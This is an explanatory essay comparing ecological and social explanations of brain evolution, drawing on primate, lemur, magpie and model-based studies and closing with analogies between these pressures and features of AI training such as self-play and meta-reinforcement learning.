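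Dunbar and Shultz also argue that primates fall into four parallel clusters, and that a single line through all of them understates the effect of group size. Allowing for the clusters raises the share of variation explained from 45% to 93%. But as with Dunbar's other clusters, sorting primates this way itself improves the fit, so the higher figure is weak evidence for the social hypothesis.

The reply rebuts the broadest reading of Wartel and colleagues' results. Adding or removing a predictor changes what a regression estimates, so different results do not show that the question about brains cannot be answered. But the reply does not account for Powell and colleagues' matched comparison, in which the significant predictor changed with the source of the data even though the hypothesis, species and brain sizes stayed the same.

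## Do hard foraging or group living make animals better at solving problems?

Behavioural tests measure problem-solving more directly than brain size does. Some researchers give the same test to many species, which may reveal evolved differences. Others compare members of one species that live in different conditions, but the differences they find often reflect what the animals have experienced during their own lives, which is closer to learning than to evolution.

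### Two tests, 36 species

MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Self-Control*, compared 567 mammals and birds from 36 species on two simple tests. In the A-not-B task, the animal finds food in container A three times in a row. The experimenter then puts food in A again but moves it to container B while the animal watches. The animal passes if it searches B rather than A. In the cylinder task, the animal first learns to take food from the end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to the end again instead of bumping into the wall in front of the food.

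Species with larger brains generally did better, and absolute brain size predicted scores much better than relative brain size. The Asian elephant was an exception, with the largest brain in the sample and the lowest score on the A-not-B task. Among primates, species that eat more kinds of food also did better, but neither the share of fruit in the diet nor the size of the whole group or foraging party predicted performance. Dietary breadth and absolute brain size together accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in the primates' combined scores. Field researchers had also tended to see more innovation, tool use and deception in the primate species with higher scores, even after allowing for how much attention each species had received.

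This result favours the ecological hypothesis but doesn't establish the cause. MacLean and colleagues suggest that flexible animals may be better at exploiting new foods when their usual ones run short. A broad diet may also supply the energy for a large brain, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since dietary breadth still predicted scores after accounting for brain size.

Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, reanalysed the primate scores and reached a different conclusion. They used principal components analysis, which finds sets of variables that rise and fall together. A-not-B scores varied with group size and daily travel, while cylinder scores varied more with the share of fruit in the diet. They argue that the A-not-B task measures an ability that holds groups together, because an animal that wants to keep feeding must stop when its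 companions rest.

The reanalysis has three weaknesses. It left out dietary breadth, the one feature of diet that had predicted performance. It treated daily travel as a social measure, although Bouret and colleagues had used it to measure how difficult foraging is. It did not correct for ancestry, although MacLean and colleagues had found that related species tend to have similar scores. It therefore gives little reason to prefer group size to dietary breadth as a predictor of performance.

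### Does self-control show planning?

Planning often requires an animal to give up something now for something better later. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, call this ability self-control and distinguish it from motor self-regulation, which only requires holding back a useless movement. The cylinder and A-not-B tasks involve no choice between a small reward now and a larger one later, so Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, objected that the 36-species study offers no insight into how self-control evolved.

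An animal can even pass the cylinder task with a reactive rule. If going to the end of the opaque tube always brought food, it may repeat that movement when the tube is transparent. For this reason, Ashton, Ridley and colleagues left out the opaque tube when they tested wild Australian magpies (*Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness*, 2018). An animal could hardly carry out a plan without some ability to hold back, but holding back does not show that the animal has a plan.

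Ravens and their relatives match great apes in motor self-regulation despite having far smaller brains, which also weakens the link with absolute brain size. Kabadayi and colleagues note in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017) that the 36-species study included very few birds.

These tests may not all measure the same ability. Scores on the cylinder and A-not-B tasks were moderately correlated across 23 species (r = 0.53). But when Dunbar and Shultz compared a wider range of self-control tests, most of the correlations were not significant, though each comparison covered seven species or fewer. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, reviewed 143 papers and concluded that the common tests often lack validity and reliability. The cylinder task and its variants were the most widely used. Only about 4% of the papers tested whether animals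 hold back in front of others, so the research may underestimate the effect of group living on self-control.

### Lemurs that are good at stealing

Living in groups might make animals better at solving problems in general, or only better at dealing with their companions. If it improves only social skills, the social hypothesis could be right about those skills and still fail to explain why some animals are good at finding hidden food. Similarly, the skills that AI systems learn by playing games against other agents may not transfer to other tasks.

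MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested this with 96 lemurs of six species. Lemurs suit the question because their group size is not correlated with their brain size. In the social test, two people each sat behind a piece of food, but only one could see their piece. That person snatched the food away if the lemur approached it, so the lemur did better to steal from the other person, who had turned away, sat side-on with the food behind their head, or wore a blindfold. Taken together, the lemurs did better than chance in the first two cases but not with the blindfold.

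| Species | Typical group size | Correct choices in the social test |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-tailed lemur | 15.6 | 75% |
| Black lemur | 9.9 | 58% |
| Brown lemur | 8.5 | 63% |
| Coquerel's sifaka | 6.1 | 64% |
| Ruffed lemur | 5.4 | 48% |
| Mongoose lemur | 3.0 | 55% |

Each additional group member was associated with a score about 1.65 percentage points higher on the social test. Group size had no significant effect on the cylinder task, which was the non-social test. Ruffed lemurs, which eat a lot of fruit, were the worst at stealing but did best on the cylinder task. Among the 26 animals that completed both tests, doing well on one did not predict doing well on the other. Brain size did not predict success on either.

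MacLean and colleagues took this as evidence that group living favours social skills specifically, but the difference between the tests is uncertain. In the cylinder task, the estimated effect of each additional group member was 0.65 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5. Six species are too few to rule out an effect as large as the one in the social test. The social result is also weaker without the ring-tailed lemur, because group size then predicted success only when the person had turned away completely.

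The difference between species may also come partly from individual experience. All the lemurs lived at the Duke Lemur Center in North Carolina, which keeps them in groups typical of their species when possible. A ring-tailed lemur may be better at stealing food because its ancestors lived in large groups, or because it has itself lived among many competitors.

### Does hard foraging have narrow effects too?

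Difficult foraging can also improve one skill without improving others. Ashton and colleagues' review of differences within species lists several studies of chickadees, small North American birds that store food. Mountain chickadees at high altitude had better spatial memory than those lower down, and more neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in remembering places. Another study of the same species tested reversal learning, in which an animal learns which option hides food and must then switch when the food moves to the other option. The high-altitude birds did no better at this, and some results favoured the birds from lower down.

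Unpredictable surroundings seem to have a broader effect. In the same review, a cichlid fish learned associations better when its environment had been unpredictable, and woodpecker finches from less predictable conditions were better at reversal learning. Good memory helps an animal find food that stays where it was stored, as Milton argued it does for fruit trees. The cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts that the ability to learn anew helps when the environment changes. The evidence for this distinction is still thin, and comparisons of wild populations cannot by themselves separate inherited differences from the effects of experience.

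### Magpies that grow up in a crowd

The best evidence that group living improves general ability comes from Australian magpies. Ashton and colleagues tested 56 wild adults from 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds. Each bird was given the cylinder task and three others. It had to learn which of two shades of blue marked the lid over a piece of cheese, learn the reverse a day later, and remember which of eight covered wells held food. None of these tasks involved other magpies, yet birds from larger groups did better on all four. Birds that did well on one task also tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for about 65% of the variation in their scores.

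This is the opposite of the lemur result, but the magpie study compared members of one species, and the difference between groups probably arises during the birds' lives. The researchers tested young magpies 100, 200 and 300 days after they left the nest. Group size made no difference at 100 days, but the young from larger groups did better at 200 and 300 days. Inherited differences between groups are unlikely to explain this, because more than 82% of chicks have a father from outside the group. But the later tests were small, with 15 birds at 200 days and ten at 300.

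It is also possible that birds in larger groups want the food more. Every task offered cheese, and a bird that faces more competition for food may try harder to get it. Ashton and colleagues found that body size, foraging efficiency and time spent on the tasks did not explain the results. But they did not measure appetite directly, for instance by giving each bird unlimited food and seeing how much it ate.

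An effect of upbringing could still matter for evolution. Among 22 female magpies, those with higher scores raised more young to independence, regardless of group size. If some of the differences in ability are inherited, natural selection could favour better problem-solvers. The study did not test for inheritance, so the result suggests a possible benefit of problem-solving ability but does not show that group living has led magpies to evolve more of it.

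Group size is also a poor measure of what an individual bird has to deal with. For *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies* (2024), Speechley, Ashton and colleagues spent 765 hours recording which magpies fought each other and which called together, and gave the birds new versions of the coloured-lid task. Birds involved in aggression with more group members learned more slowly, although the researchers had expected birds that interacted more often, and with more companions, to learn faster. Frequently attacked birds learned faster, but mainly in the breeding season.

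A frequently attacked bird may need to learn which postures and calls come before an attack. But stress or personality could also explain the pattern, and nobody manipulated how often the birds fought. Birds with more opponents learned more slowly, which is hard to reconcile with any version of the social hypothesis in which each additional relationship gives an animal more mental practice.

Among 33 birds whose groups had stayed fairly stable for four years, Speechley and colleagues found that each additional adult in the group was associated with about 7% fewer trials to learn the task. In the main analysis of 47 birds, which included some whose groups had recently split, group size was not among the best predictors. That would make sense if ability depends on years of living in a large group rather than on the group's current size.

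### Support across 103 studies

Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024) tested the social hypothesis across many species, not just magpies, in *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis*. They combined 584 effect sizes from 103 studies of animals in 17 taxonomic orders. An effect size expresses the strength of a result on a common scale, so that researchers can average results from different experiments. The averages supported the hypothesis in comparisons between and within species and in studies of development. Support did not differ significantly between brain measurements and tests of performance, between wild and captive animals, or between kinds of animal.

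The last of these comparisons is weaker than it sounds because there were only about six studies per order on average, too few to reveal modest differences between orders. *Does the Post‐Natal Social Environment Influence Cognitive Development in a Social Gecko?* (2025) cites the meta-analysis but notes that research is still biased towards mammals and birds, so the average may not hold for reptiles, fish or invertebrates. In one experiment on tree skinks, which are lizards that live in families, rearing the young alone did not affect their learning.

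Another problem, which Ashton and colleagues raise in their review, is that many experiments on upbringing compare animals reared together with animals reared alone. Isolation is stressful for a social species, so the isolated animals may do worse because stress harmed them, not because living in a group made the others better at solving problems.

Speechley and colleagues searched for studies that tested the social hypothesis, so their result doesn't show that group living matters more than foraging. The average effect can also be positive even if group living has no effect, or a negative one, in some species.

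### When living in a group makes life simpler

Pied babblers are one such species. They breed cooperatively, as Australian magpies do, but babblers from larger groups did no better on tests of associative learning, reversal learning and inhibition. *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* (Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the contrast to how predictable a bird's companions are. In a magpie group, several females breed, most members are not close relatives, and each bird may or may not help to raise a given brood. In a babbler group, the members are relatives, only the dominant birds breed and the rest help, so each bird has less to work out.

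Hahn and colleagues use uncertainty in the sense of information theory, where it is high if several outcomes are equally likely and low if one is much likelier than the rest. The standard measure, in bits, is

uncertainty = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each outcome. If a companion is as likely to steal an animal's food as to leave it alone, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the companion leaves the food alone 95% of the time, it falls to about 0.29 bits. Ten companions of the reliable sort may therefore be easier to live with than four of the unreliable sort.

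Groups can also remove uncertainty about the rest of the world. An animal that flees when its neighbours flee does not have to spot the predator or know which neighbour moved first. Hahn and colleagues argue that group living can therefore reduce the need for cognition, whereas most social accounts treat companions mainly as a source of problems. In their view, keeping track of individuals is useful when the same animals meet repeatedly, behave differently from one another and have conflicting interests. This fits Hardie and Cooney's suggestion that competition demands more of a bird's brain than cooperation does.

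Even then, the skill that evolves may be narrow. Queens of the paper wasp *Polistes fuscatus* sometimes share a nest and compete within it, and they can recognise one another's faces. In the related *Polistes metricus*, queens nest alone and have not evolved this ability. The wasps are a clearer case of an evolved difference than the magpies, but recognising faces is a much narrower ability than solving problems in general.

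The argument about uncertainty is so far mostly an interpretation of existing results. Magpies and babblers differ in many ways besides kinship and breeding, and comparing two species cannot show which difference matters. Hahn and colleagues also point out that animals help shape their social surroundings by choosing whom to approach, avoid or help. A clever animal's own choices may therefore lead it into a more complicated society.

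## Which pressures produce large brains in mathematical models?

Data on living species rarely show whether group living or large brains came first. In a mathematical model, researchers specify how much energy a brain uses, what it does for the animal and which problems the animal faces, then calculate the brain size that evolves. They can change one problem, keep everything else the same, and see whether a larger or smaller brain evolves.

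Models are especially useful for studying human brain evolution. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) point out that the human brain expanded in a single lineage and no experiment can repeat this. The causes of brain expansion in other primates may not apply to humans. McElreath recalls the statistician Ronald Fisher's advice for inferring causes without experiments, which was to "make your theories elaborate". An elaborate model predicts brain and body size in kilograms, so data can easily contradict it, and researchers can then look for the assumption that failed.

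The models give different results for social life largely because they assume different uses for the brain. Ecological challenges enlarge the brain in a model where skill brings in energy, while social challenges enlarge it in models where skill is useful only for dealing with other individuals.

### Dividing energy between brain, body and reproduction

The most detailed model is the one González-Forero and Gardner published in 2018. It represents a population of females whose bodies consist of brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. Each tissue needs energy for maintenance, and a female can spend what is left on growth:

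growth of a tissue = share of spare energy × spare energy / energy needed to build a kilogram of it

In the model, a female's genes set how much of her energy goes to her brain, her body and reproduction at each age. Energy that goes to the brain can't also go to the other two. The researchers look for the growth schedule that natural selection would settle on, one that no rare mutant could beat by leaving more offspring.

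The brain earns its share because it uses part of its energy to learn and remember skills, which help the female get more energy. The model measures skill in terabytes:

change in skill = (s × energy used by the brain − m × skill) / energy needed to learn a terabyte

Here s is the fraction of the brain's energy that goes to these skills, and m is the energy needed to remember one terabyte for a year. An adult's brain has stopped growing, and her skill levels off when the two terms in brackets are equal. If b is the energy a kilogram of brain uses in a year, then

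adult skill = (s × b / m) × brain mass

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) gives s as 0.5, b as 313 megajoules and m as 50 megajoules. With these values, each kilogram of adult brain supports about 3.1 terabytes of skill, and a human-sized brain supports about 4 terabytes. One rough estimate of the human neocortex's storage capacity is far higher, at 600 terabytes, but the model counts only skills for getting energy.

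In the model, an adult with a brain twice as large therefore has twice the skill. The model represents intelligence as an amount of stored know-how, much as Milton's argument about fruit trees did, and does not distinguish remembering a technique from working out a new one.

### Four kinds of challenge

Females get energy by overcoming four kinds of challenge:

- In an ecological challenge, a female acts alone against nature, for example by foraging.
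- In a cooperative challenge, she and a partner of the same age act together against nature.
- In competition between individuals, she tries to get energy at the expense of another female.
- In competition between groups, she and a partner compete against another pair.

González-Forero and Gardner calculate how often she succeeds as

success = competence / (competence + difficulty)

Competence rises with skill. The difficulty of ecological and cooperative challenges is fixed, but the difficulty of competitive ones equals the rivals' competence, which evolves. When a young female fails, her mother makes up part of the shortfall.

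The researchers tried two formulas for competence. In both, each extra terabyte of skill eventually adds less to a female's success. In the formula with weakly diminishing returns, competence is e^(0.6 × skill), and the difficulty of an ecological challenge is 1.15. A female with no skill succeeds 47% of the time. One terabyte raises this to 61%, two to 74%, three to 84% and four to 91%. The fourth terabyte adds less than half as much as the first. With strongly diminishing returns, success levels off sooner, so a female has less reason to keep learning.

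In the model, brains and bodies of human size evolved only with weakly diminishing returns. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could keep returns high, because young people who have mastered the basic skills can keep learning from others. But the model includes no teaching or copying, only a curve of returns that culture might explain, so McElreath calls the connection with culture speculative.

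### The best fit for humans

González-Forero and Gardner ran the model with many mixtures of the four challenges and compared the results with the brain and body of an average woman. The mixture that fit best was 60% ecological, 30% cooperative and 10% competition between groups, with no competition between individuals. It produced a brain of 1.28 kg, close to the real average of about 1.31 kg.

These percentages are shares of the challenges a female faces and don't measure how much each type of challenge contributed to brain growth. In the model, ecological challenges alone produced brains and bodies on the scale of Neanderthals, whose brains were larger than ours, and adding social challenges reduced both to human size.

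Cooperation shrinks brains because a female can rely on her partner's skill. In the version that fits humans best, a pair's skill is the square root of the product of the partners' skills. If both partners have 4 terabytes of skill and hers drops to 3, the pair's skill falls to about 3.5, and her success in cooperative challenges falls from 91% to 87%. If she were foraging alone, it would fall to 84%. With a partner, a smaller brain reduces her success only about half as much but saves the same amount of energy. Every female has the same incentive, so the whole population evolves smaller brains. González-Forero and Gardner point to naked mole rats, which are the most specialised cooperative breeders among the mole rats and have the smallest relative brain size.

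Competition between individuals favours larger brains at first, because a female with 1 terabyte more skill than her rival succeeds about 65% of the time. But equally skilled rivals each succeed half the time, whether they have 1 terabyte or 4, so once the rest of the population catches up, the advantage is gone and everyone has a larger brain to fuel. Humphrey's ratchet works in the same way, but he did not calculate whether the animals could get enough energy to keep it going.

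In the model, competition between individuals often fails to produce larger brains. Brain size may rise and fall in cycles, or energy may become so hard to get that growing a brain is no longer advantageous and females reproduce early. With weakly diminishing returns, some competition between individuals leads to larger brains, but the bodies that evolve are too small for humans. Competition between groups usually makes brains smaller, probably because individuals also have a partner to rely on. Bodies shrink even more, however, so relative brain size increases. A comparative study that used relative brain size could therefore associate competition between groups with large brains even though it had made brains smaller.

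The close fit to humans is weaker evidence than it may seem. The researchers adjusted three proportions, as well as the returns to skill and the form of cooperation, to match only two numbers, adult brain mass and adult body mass. They also had to choose nine other values that nobody had measured precisely, such as the energy needed to learn a skill. They picked values that gave realistic human growth when all the challenges were ecological, then kept them when they added social challenges. This may have favoured the ecological explanation.

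However, the model did not match the small-brained *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* or the australopithecine *Australopithecus afarensis*, though it did match five other species of our genus. The reasons cooperation and competition may fail to enlarge brains also apply more broadly than the exact percentages.

McElreath thought this analysis clearly favored ecology, but warned that some predictions depend on details such as how skill translates into reproductive success. Better data on how fast people gain skills as they grow up would help, but little is available. He also noted that the results have no clear significance for other species, because the model is only about humans. So it can't settle the dispute between DeCasien and Dunbar over primates in general.

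### Brain growth as a by-product

The 2018 analysis calculated only where evolution would end up. González-Forero later used the same model to follow evolution step by step, starting from females with brains and bodies like those of australopithecines. When he switched to the mixture of challenges that fits humans, along with weakly diminishing returns, the brain grew from about 0.6 to 1.3 kg, the body from about 30 to 50 kg, and adult skill from 2 to 4 terabytes.

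He could also separate the traits that selection acted on directly from those that changed along with them. The only trait under direct selection was the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determines fertility in the model. In simplified form, the equation for brain size at any age is

change in brain size ∝ sum over ages of (covariance of brain size with follicle count at that age × selection on follicle count at that age)

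The covariance is positive when mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles. These mutations spread because of their effect on follicles, and the brain grows as a by-product. If the covariance were zero at every age, brain size would not evolve.

Hard ecological challenges and weakly diminishing returns make brain size covary positively with follicle count later in life, probably because a female who builds a large brain in childhood can get more energy as an adult and use it to reproduce. In this account, selection favours only fertility, and ecology and culture enlarge the brain by changing how growth and fertility are linked.

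González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the human brain in the model a spandrel, a term that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed from architecture for a by-product of selection for something else. A spandrel can still be useful, and in the model the brain enables a female to get energy.

The by-product result follows from the simplifying assumptions that every female has the same chance of survival whatever her brain size, and that fertility depends directly only on follicles. Selection can therefore act directly only on follicles, which González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge is perhaps trivial in hindsight. If skill also helped females escape predators, there would be direct selection for skill. Many biologists would still say that selection favours a brain that spreads by bringing in energy for reproduction. The result is therefore compatible with the ecological hypothesis,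 and mainly gives a stricter account of how selection would work.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite evidence of genetic links between brain and fertility, including a large overlap between the genes active in the brain and in the testis. But the model requires genes that increase both brain size and fertility, and a gene can be active in both organs without having both effects.

The outcome also depended on the ancestors. González-Forero found that, with the human mixture of challenges, large brains evolved only if the ancestors could already grow large bodies. From a different starting point, the brain disappeared. When all challenges were ecological, brains grew even without large-bodied ancestors. The same social conditions could therefore have opposite effects in two lineages, which is another reason to expect comparative studies to disagree.

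The predicted path of evolution matches the fossils less well than the predicted endpoint. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles estimated how long each step of the model would take and found that Neanderthals in the model reached their full brain size far too early. Predicted brain size in *Homo habilis*, an early member of our genus, swung between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling at the right value.

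The model was more successful with the timing of cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. It matched the fossil brains only if returns to skill changed from strongly to weakly diminishing after *Homo erectus* and before *Homo heidelbergensis*. This timing fits with stone tools, which suggest that cumulative culture arose in the Middle Pleistocene. The researchers had chosen the change to match brain and body sizes, not tools, so the agreement is some independent support for the idea that culture played a role.

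### Brains that store what others know

Muthukrishna and colleagues model culture explicitly, starting from their assumptions that larger brains are harder to support but can hold more useful knowledge. In their simulation, an animal's chance of dying before it reproduces is

death rate = (brain size² / 10,000) × e^(−λ × knowledge / brain size)

Knowledge can't exceed brain size, and λ measures how much knowledge helps survival. If λ is 1, an animal whose brain has size 50 and is full of knowledge has a 9% chance of dying. If its brain grew to 60 but it learned nothing more, the chance would rise to 16%. Filling the extra space would lower the chance only to 13%, so larger brains don't improve survival even when full. They spread because animals that know more have more offspring, and because groups that know more can support more members.

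The simulation began with 50 groups of ten animals and ran for 200,000 generations. Each animal learned either by trial and error or by copying its parent. It might then get a second chance to learn, alone or from another adult in its group. Brain size and the tendency to copy both evolved. Depending on the settings, the simulated species ended up in one of three regimes.

Most species learned mainly by themselves, and some of these still evolved large brains. Basava and colleagues later drew on this regime for their predictions about cephalopods. In the second regime, species learned mainly from others. Copying was of little use at first because there was little knowledge to copy, so it spread only after individual learners had produced enough.

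The third regime was runaway culture, in which knowledge accumulated and brains grew to hold it. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a species as having cumulative culture if an individual had less than a 0.1% chance of acquiring the group's average knowledge alone. Runaway culture required an environment where knowledge brought large benefits, ancestors that were good at learning alone, and very accurate copying. Copying had to preserve nearly 100% of the knowledge when the simulation started with individual learners, but about 85% was enough when it started with animals that already copied one another.

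Strong competition to reproduce made runaway culture less likely. If the animals with the most knowledge had most of the offspring, brains grew quickly, but the population soon consisted almost entirely of large-brained animals that learned on their own. Their tendency to copy then varied too little for copying to spread, and such populations often died out.

The model also offers a new explanation for the link between group size and brain size in primates. None of its equations connects the two directly, but they were correlated across simulated species, at 0.72 among social learners and 0.42 among individual learners. Knowledge supports both larger brains and larger groups, and larger groups contain more knowledge to copy. The researchers suggest that this is why the correlation appears in primates but not in carnivores or ungulates, which copy one another less. But the correlation was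 still clear among individual learners, so the model explains a weaker link in those animals better than the absence of one.

Large brains evolve in both Muthukrishna and colleagues' model and González-Forero's energy model when learning more continues to be useful. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that large brains evolve in rich environments, by which they mean ones where a little knowledge greatly improves survival. In González-Forero's model, large brains evolve in hard environments, where challenges are hard enough for skill to make a difference. If the challenges are too hard, however, the brain does not grow at all.

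### Competing for mates and choosing when to cooperate

Other models give social life the main role. Gavrilets and Vose (2006), in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, simulated an arms race in which males compete for mates. Genes shape the brains that males use to invent and learn strategies for gaining an advantage over other males. Zyga (2006), in *The evolution of intelligence, and why our brains have shrunk*, reports that the human brain evolves over 10,000 to 20,000 generations in this model. At 25 years per generation, that is 250,000 to 500,000 years, which is fast compared with the fossil record.

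Other animals also compete for mates, but they did not evolve brains like ours. Gavrilets told Zyga that there was little agreement on why, but he was drawn to the idea that humans first had to achieve "ecological dominance". On that view, even a social arms race would depend on an ecological change.

The model also resembles the cultural ones because males learn strategies from others. Muthukrishna and colleagues think it could equally be a model of culture, and *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* treats it as an example of a more general process that works with any skill that is mentally demanding, learned accurately from others and good for reproduction. Brain growth in the model may therefore depend as much on learning from others as on rivalry.

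*Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012) studied cooperation using small artificial neural networks. Pairs of networks played one of two games over many rounds, and in each round both players chose whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows what a player received.

| | Both cooperate | Both defect | Defects against a cooperator | Cooperates with a defector |
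|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Snowdrift game | 5 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player always does better by defecting. In the snowdrift game, a player does better by cooperating if the other defects. In both games, the pair does best if both cooperate.

Each network received the two players' payoffs from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating. Between input and output, it could have up to ten neurons that did calculations and up to ten that stored memories. A network with no such neurons always made the same choice. The 50 networks in a population all played one another, and each one's fitness was its average payoff minus a penalty for every neuron. The fittest networks were most likely to reproduce, and mutations changed the connections and added or removed neurons. The researchers ran ten simulations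 of each game, each lasting 50,000 generations.

Many networks evolved strategies similar to tit-for-tat, in which a player copies its partner's last move. Some waited for two or more defections before retaliating. Selection for extra neurons was strongest when cooperation was starting to spread. At that stage, a network that responded to its partner's behaviour could benefit from cooperators without letting defectors exploit it for long.

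This pressure lasted only until most networks cooperated. A network that always cooperated then did about as well as a more complex one and needed fewer neurons, so successful cooperation made large brains less necessary, as in the energy model. These simple cooperators spread, which allowed defectors to return, and the cycle could begin again.

In the snowdrift game, McNally and colleagues also found an arms race, in which selection for intelligence grew stronger as strategies that responded to a partner's behaviour became more common. Similar arms races can occur when an AI system trains against copies of itself.

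The experiment shows that social dilemmas alone can favour larger networks, but not that they do so more than foraging would, because the networks had no food to find. McNally and colleagues measured intelligence by the number of neurons, which indicates how complex a network's behaviour could be but not whether it plans. Tit-for-tat requires remembering what a partner did but not comparing possible moves. It is a reactive rule in the sense of the maze example, so a larger network need not be doing learned optimization.

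Muthukrishna and colleagues describe two further social models. In one, by Dávid-Barrett and Dunbar, larger groups need more complex coordination, which takes more cognitive ability. In the other, by Gavrilets, competition between groups can favour the ability to collaborate, and ecological pressures then strengthen this effect. But in the energy model, competition between groups usually made brains smaller, so its effect depends on what researchers assume partners contribute.

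### What each model leaves out

Each model can only detect the pressures its designers included. The table compares the main ones.

| Model | Use of a larger brain | Main result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| González-Forero and Gardner | More skill at getting energy | Ecological challenges enlarge brains; cooperation shrinks them | Males, competition for mates, effects of skill on survival, explicit culture |
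| González-Forero | The same | Brains grow as a by-product of selection for fertility | The same |
| Muthukrishna and colleagues | Room for any useful knowledge | Brains can grow through individual or social learning; culture sometimes runs away | Separate sexes, measured energy use, any difference between ecological and social knowledge |
| Gavrilets and Vose | Better strategies for winning mates | Rivalry between males can drive rapid brain growth | Use of skill to get food |
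| McNally and colleagues | Better choices about when to cooperate | Selection favours more neurons as cooperation spreads | Food, growth of the body, learning from others |

Only the energy model compares ecological and social challenges directly, so it is the best evidence that ecology mattered more for humans. But it covers only social challenges that affect how much energy a female gets. Because it leaves out competition for mates, its finding that competition between individuals was unimportant is weak evidence about that kind of competition. The two models of mates and cooperation are not evidence against ecology, since neither includes a use for skill outside social life.

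Muthukrishna and colleagues' model can't show whether social or ecological problems matter more, because it gives a unit of knowledge the same value whether it concerns fruit trees or rivals. It does show that the choice between social and ecological explanations may be too simple, since an animal can solve an ecological problem, such as finding food, by learning from its companions.

The models also give different results for arms races because the animals compete for different things. In the energy model, rivals compete for the energy that fuels their brains, so a cleverer population has larger brains to feed without getting more food. In Gavrilets and Vose's model, males compete for mates, so a cleverer rival reduces a male's chances of having offspring without taking his food. Real primates compete for both food and mates, and a high-ranking animal may get more of each. None of the models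 in the table includes both kinds of competition, so we can't tell from them whether an arms race among real primates would keep enlarging the brain or stop for lack of energy.

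## What in AI training corresponds to a hard diet or a social group?

Training a network is more like running one of these models than like studying living primates. The developer decides which tasks the network is trained on, whether other agents are present and what earns reward, and can change one of these while keeping the rest the same. To apply the animal evidence, we need to match features of training to features of an animal's life, and the table lists plausible matches. An episode is one run of a task, such as one maze or one game, and a co-player is another agent in the same environment.

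| In animals | In training | Why they match | Weakness of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable food | Task details that are hidden or change at random between episodes | A memorised answer stops working | Random changes may be superficial and need no new behaviour |
| Extractive foraging | Long action sequences with delayed reward | The early steps bring nothing by themselves | A network can memorise a sequence that never varies |
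| Group size | Number of distinct co-players | There are more individuals to tell apart | Co-players that all behave alike add nothing to learn |
| Rivalry | Self-play | The opponent improves as the learner does | The opponent is a copy, while an animal's rivals differ from it |
| Cooperation | Shared reward | Each agent's success depends on the other | Interests are identical, while those of animals partly conflict |
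| Culture | Learning from human text or demonstrations | The learner gets knowledge it could hardly discover alone | The network usually adds nothing to the store it learns from |
| Energy used by the brain | Limits on parameters (adjustable weights) or computation | Extra capacity has a price | Selection changes brain size, but training rarely changes network size |

How closely a training task matches extractive foraging depends on how much the task varies. In a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that memorised rules of thumb are enough in a narrow domain, but not over long periods or across a wide range of environments. Memorisation may still be enough for a long task that doesn't vary, though. If a nut always opens after the same ten movements, a network can store them.

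Long tasks are also hard to learn by trial and error. If a task takes ten steps and only one of four possible movements is right at each step, an agent acting at random completes it about once in a million attempts. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) explains that reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen if the rewarded behaviour almost never occurs. A young chimpanzee avoids this problem by watching its elders, and a network can avoid it by learning from demonstrations.

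Learning to cooperate for a shared reward may be less demanding than it sounds. Hahn and colleagues note that mammals living in stable, cooperative groups of close relatives tend to have smaller brains, as social woodpeckers do. They suggest that partners whose success is closely tied may benefit from being as predictable to each other as possible. Two networks trained on a single shared reward would gain even less from being unpredictable to each other.

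Researchers have described language models' relation to culture in different but compatible ways. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes large language models as a continuation of human culture, because they learn from its accumulated record. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving work, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that language models did not really have culture, because they did not write for one another and build up knowledge of their own. A language model receives culture much as a pupil does, but cumulative culture also needs learners who add to it. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) presents a simulated world where agents can learn from experts who are present, which is closer to the chimpanzee's situation.

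### Inferring what has changed

Unpredictable food and unfamiliar companions pose the same mathematical problem. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) sets it out for tasks. At the start of each episode, the environment draws a task z from a distribution p(z), hides it from the learner and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The learner can work out how likely each z is from what it has seen:

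p(z | observations) ∝ p(z) × p(observations | z)

The best action then depends only on the current situation and these probabilities.

Suppose half the trees in a forest have ripe fruit on 80% of days and the other half on 20%. If a monkey finds fruit on its first two visits to an unfamiliar tree, the probability that the tree is one of the 80% trees is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%. Suppose also that half of the monkey's possible companions share food 80% of the time and the other half 20%. If a new companion shares on the first two occasions, the same calculation gives a 94% probability that it is one of the more generous half.

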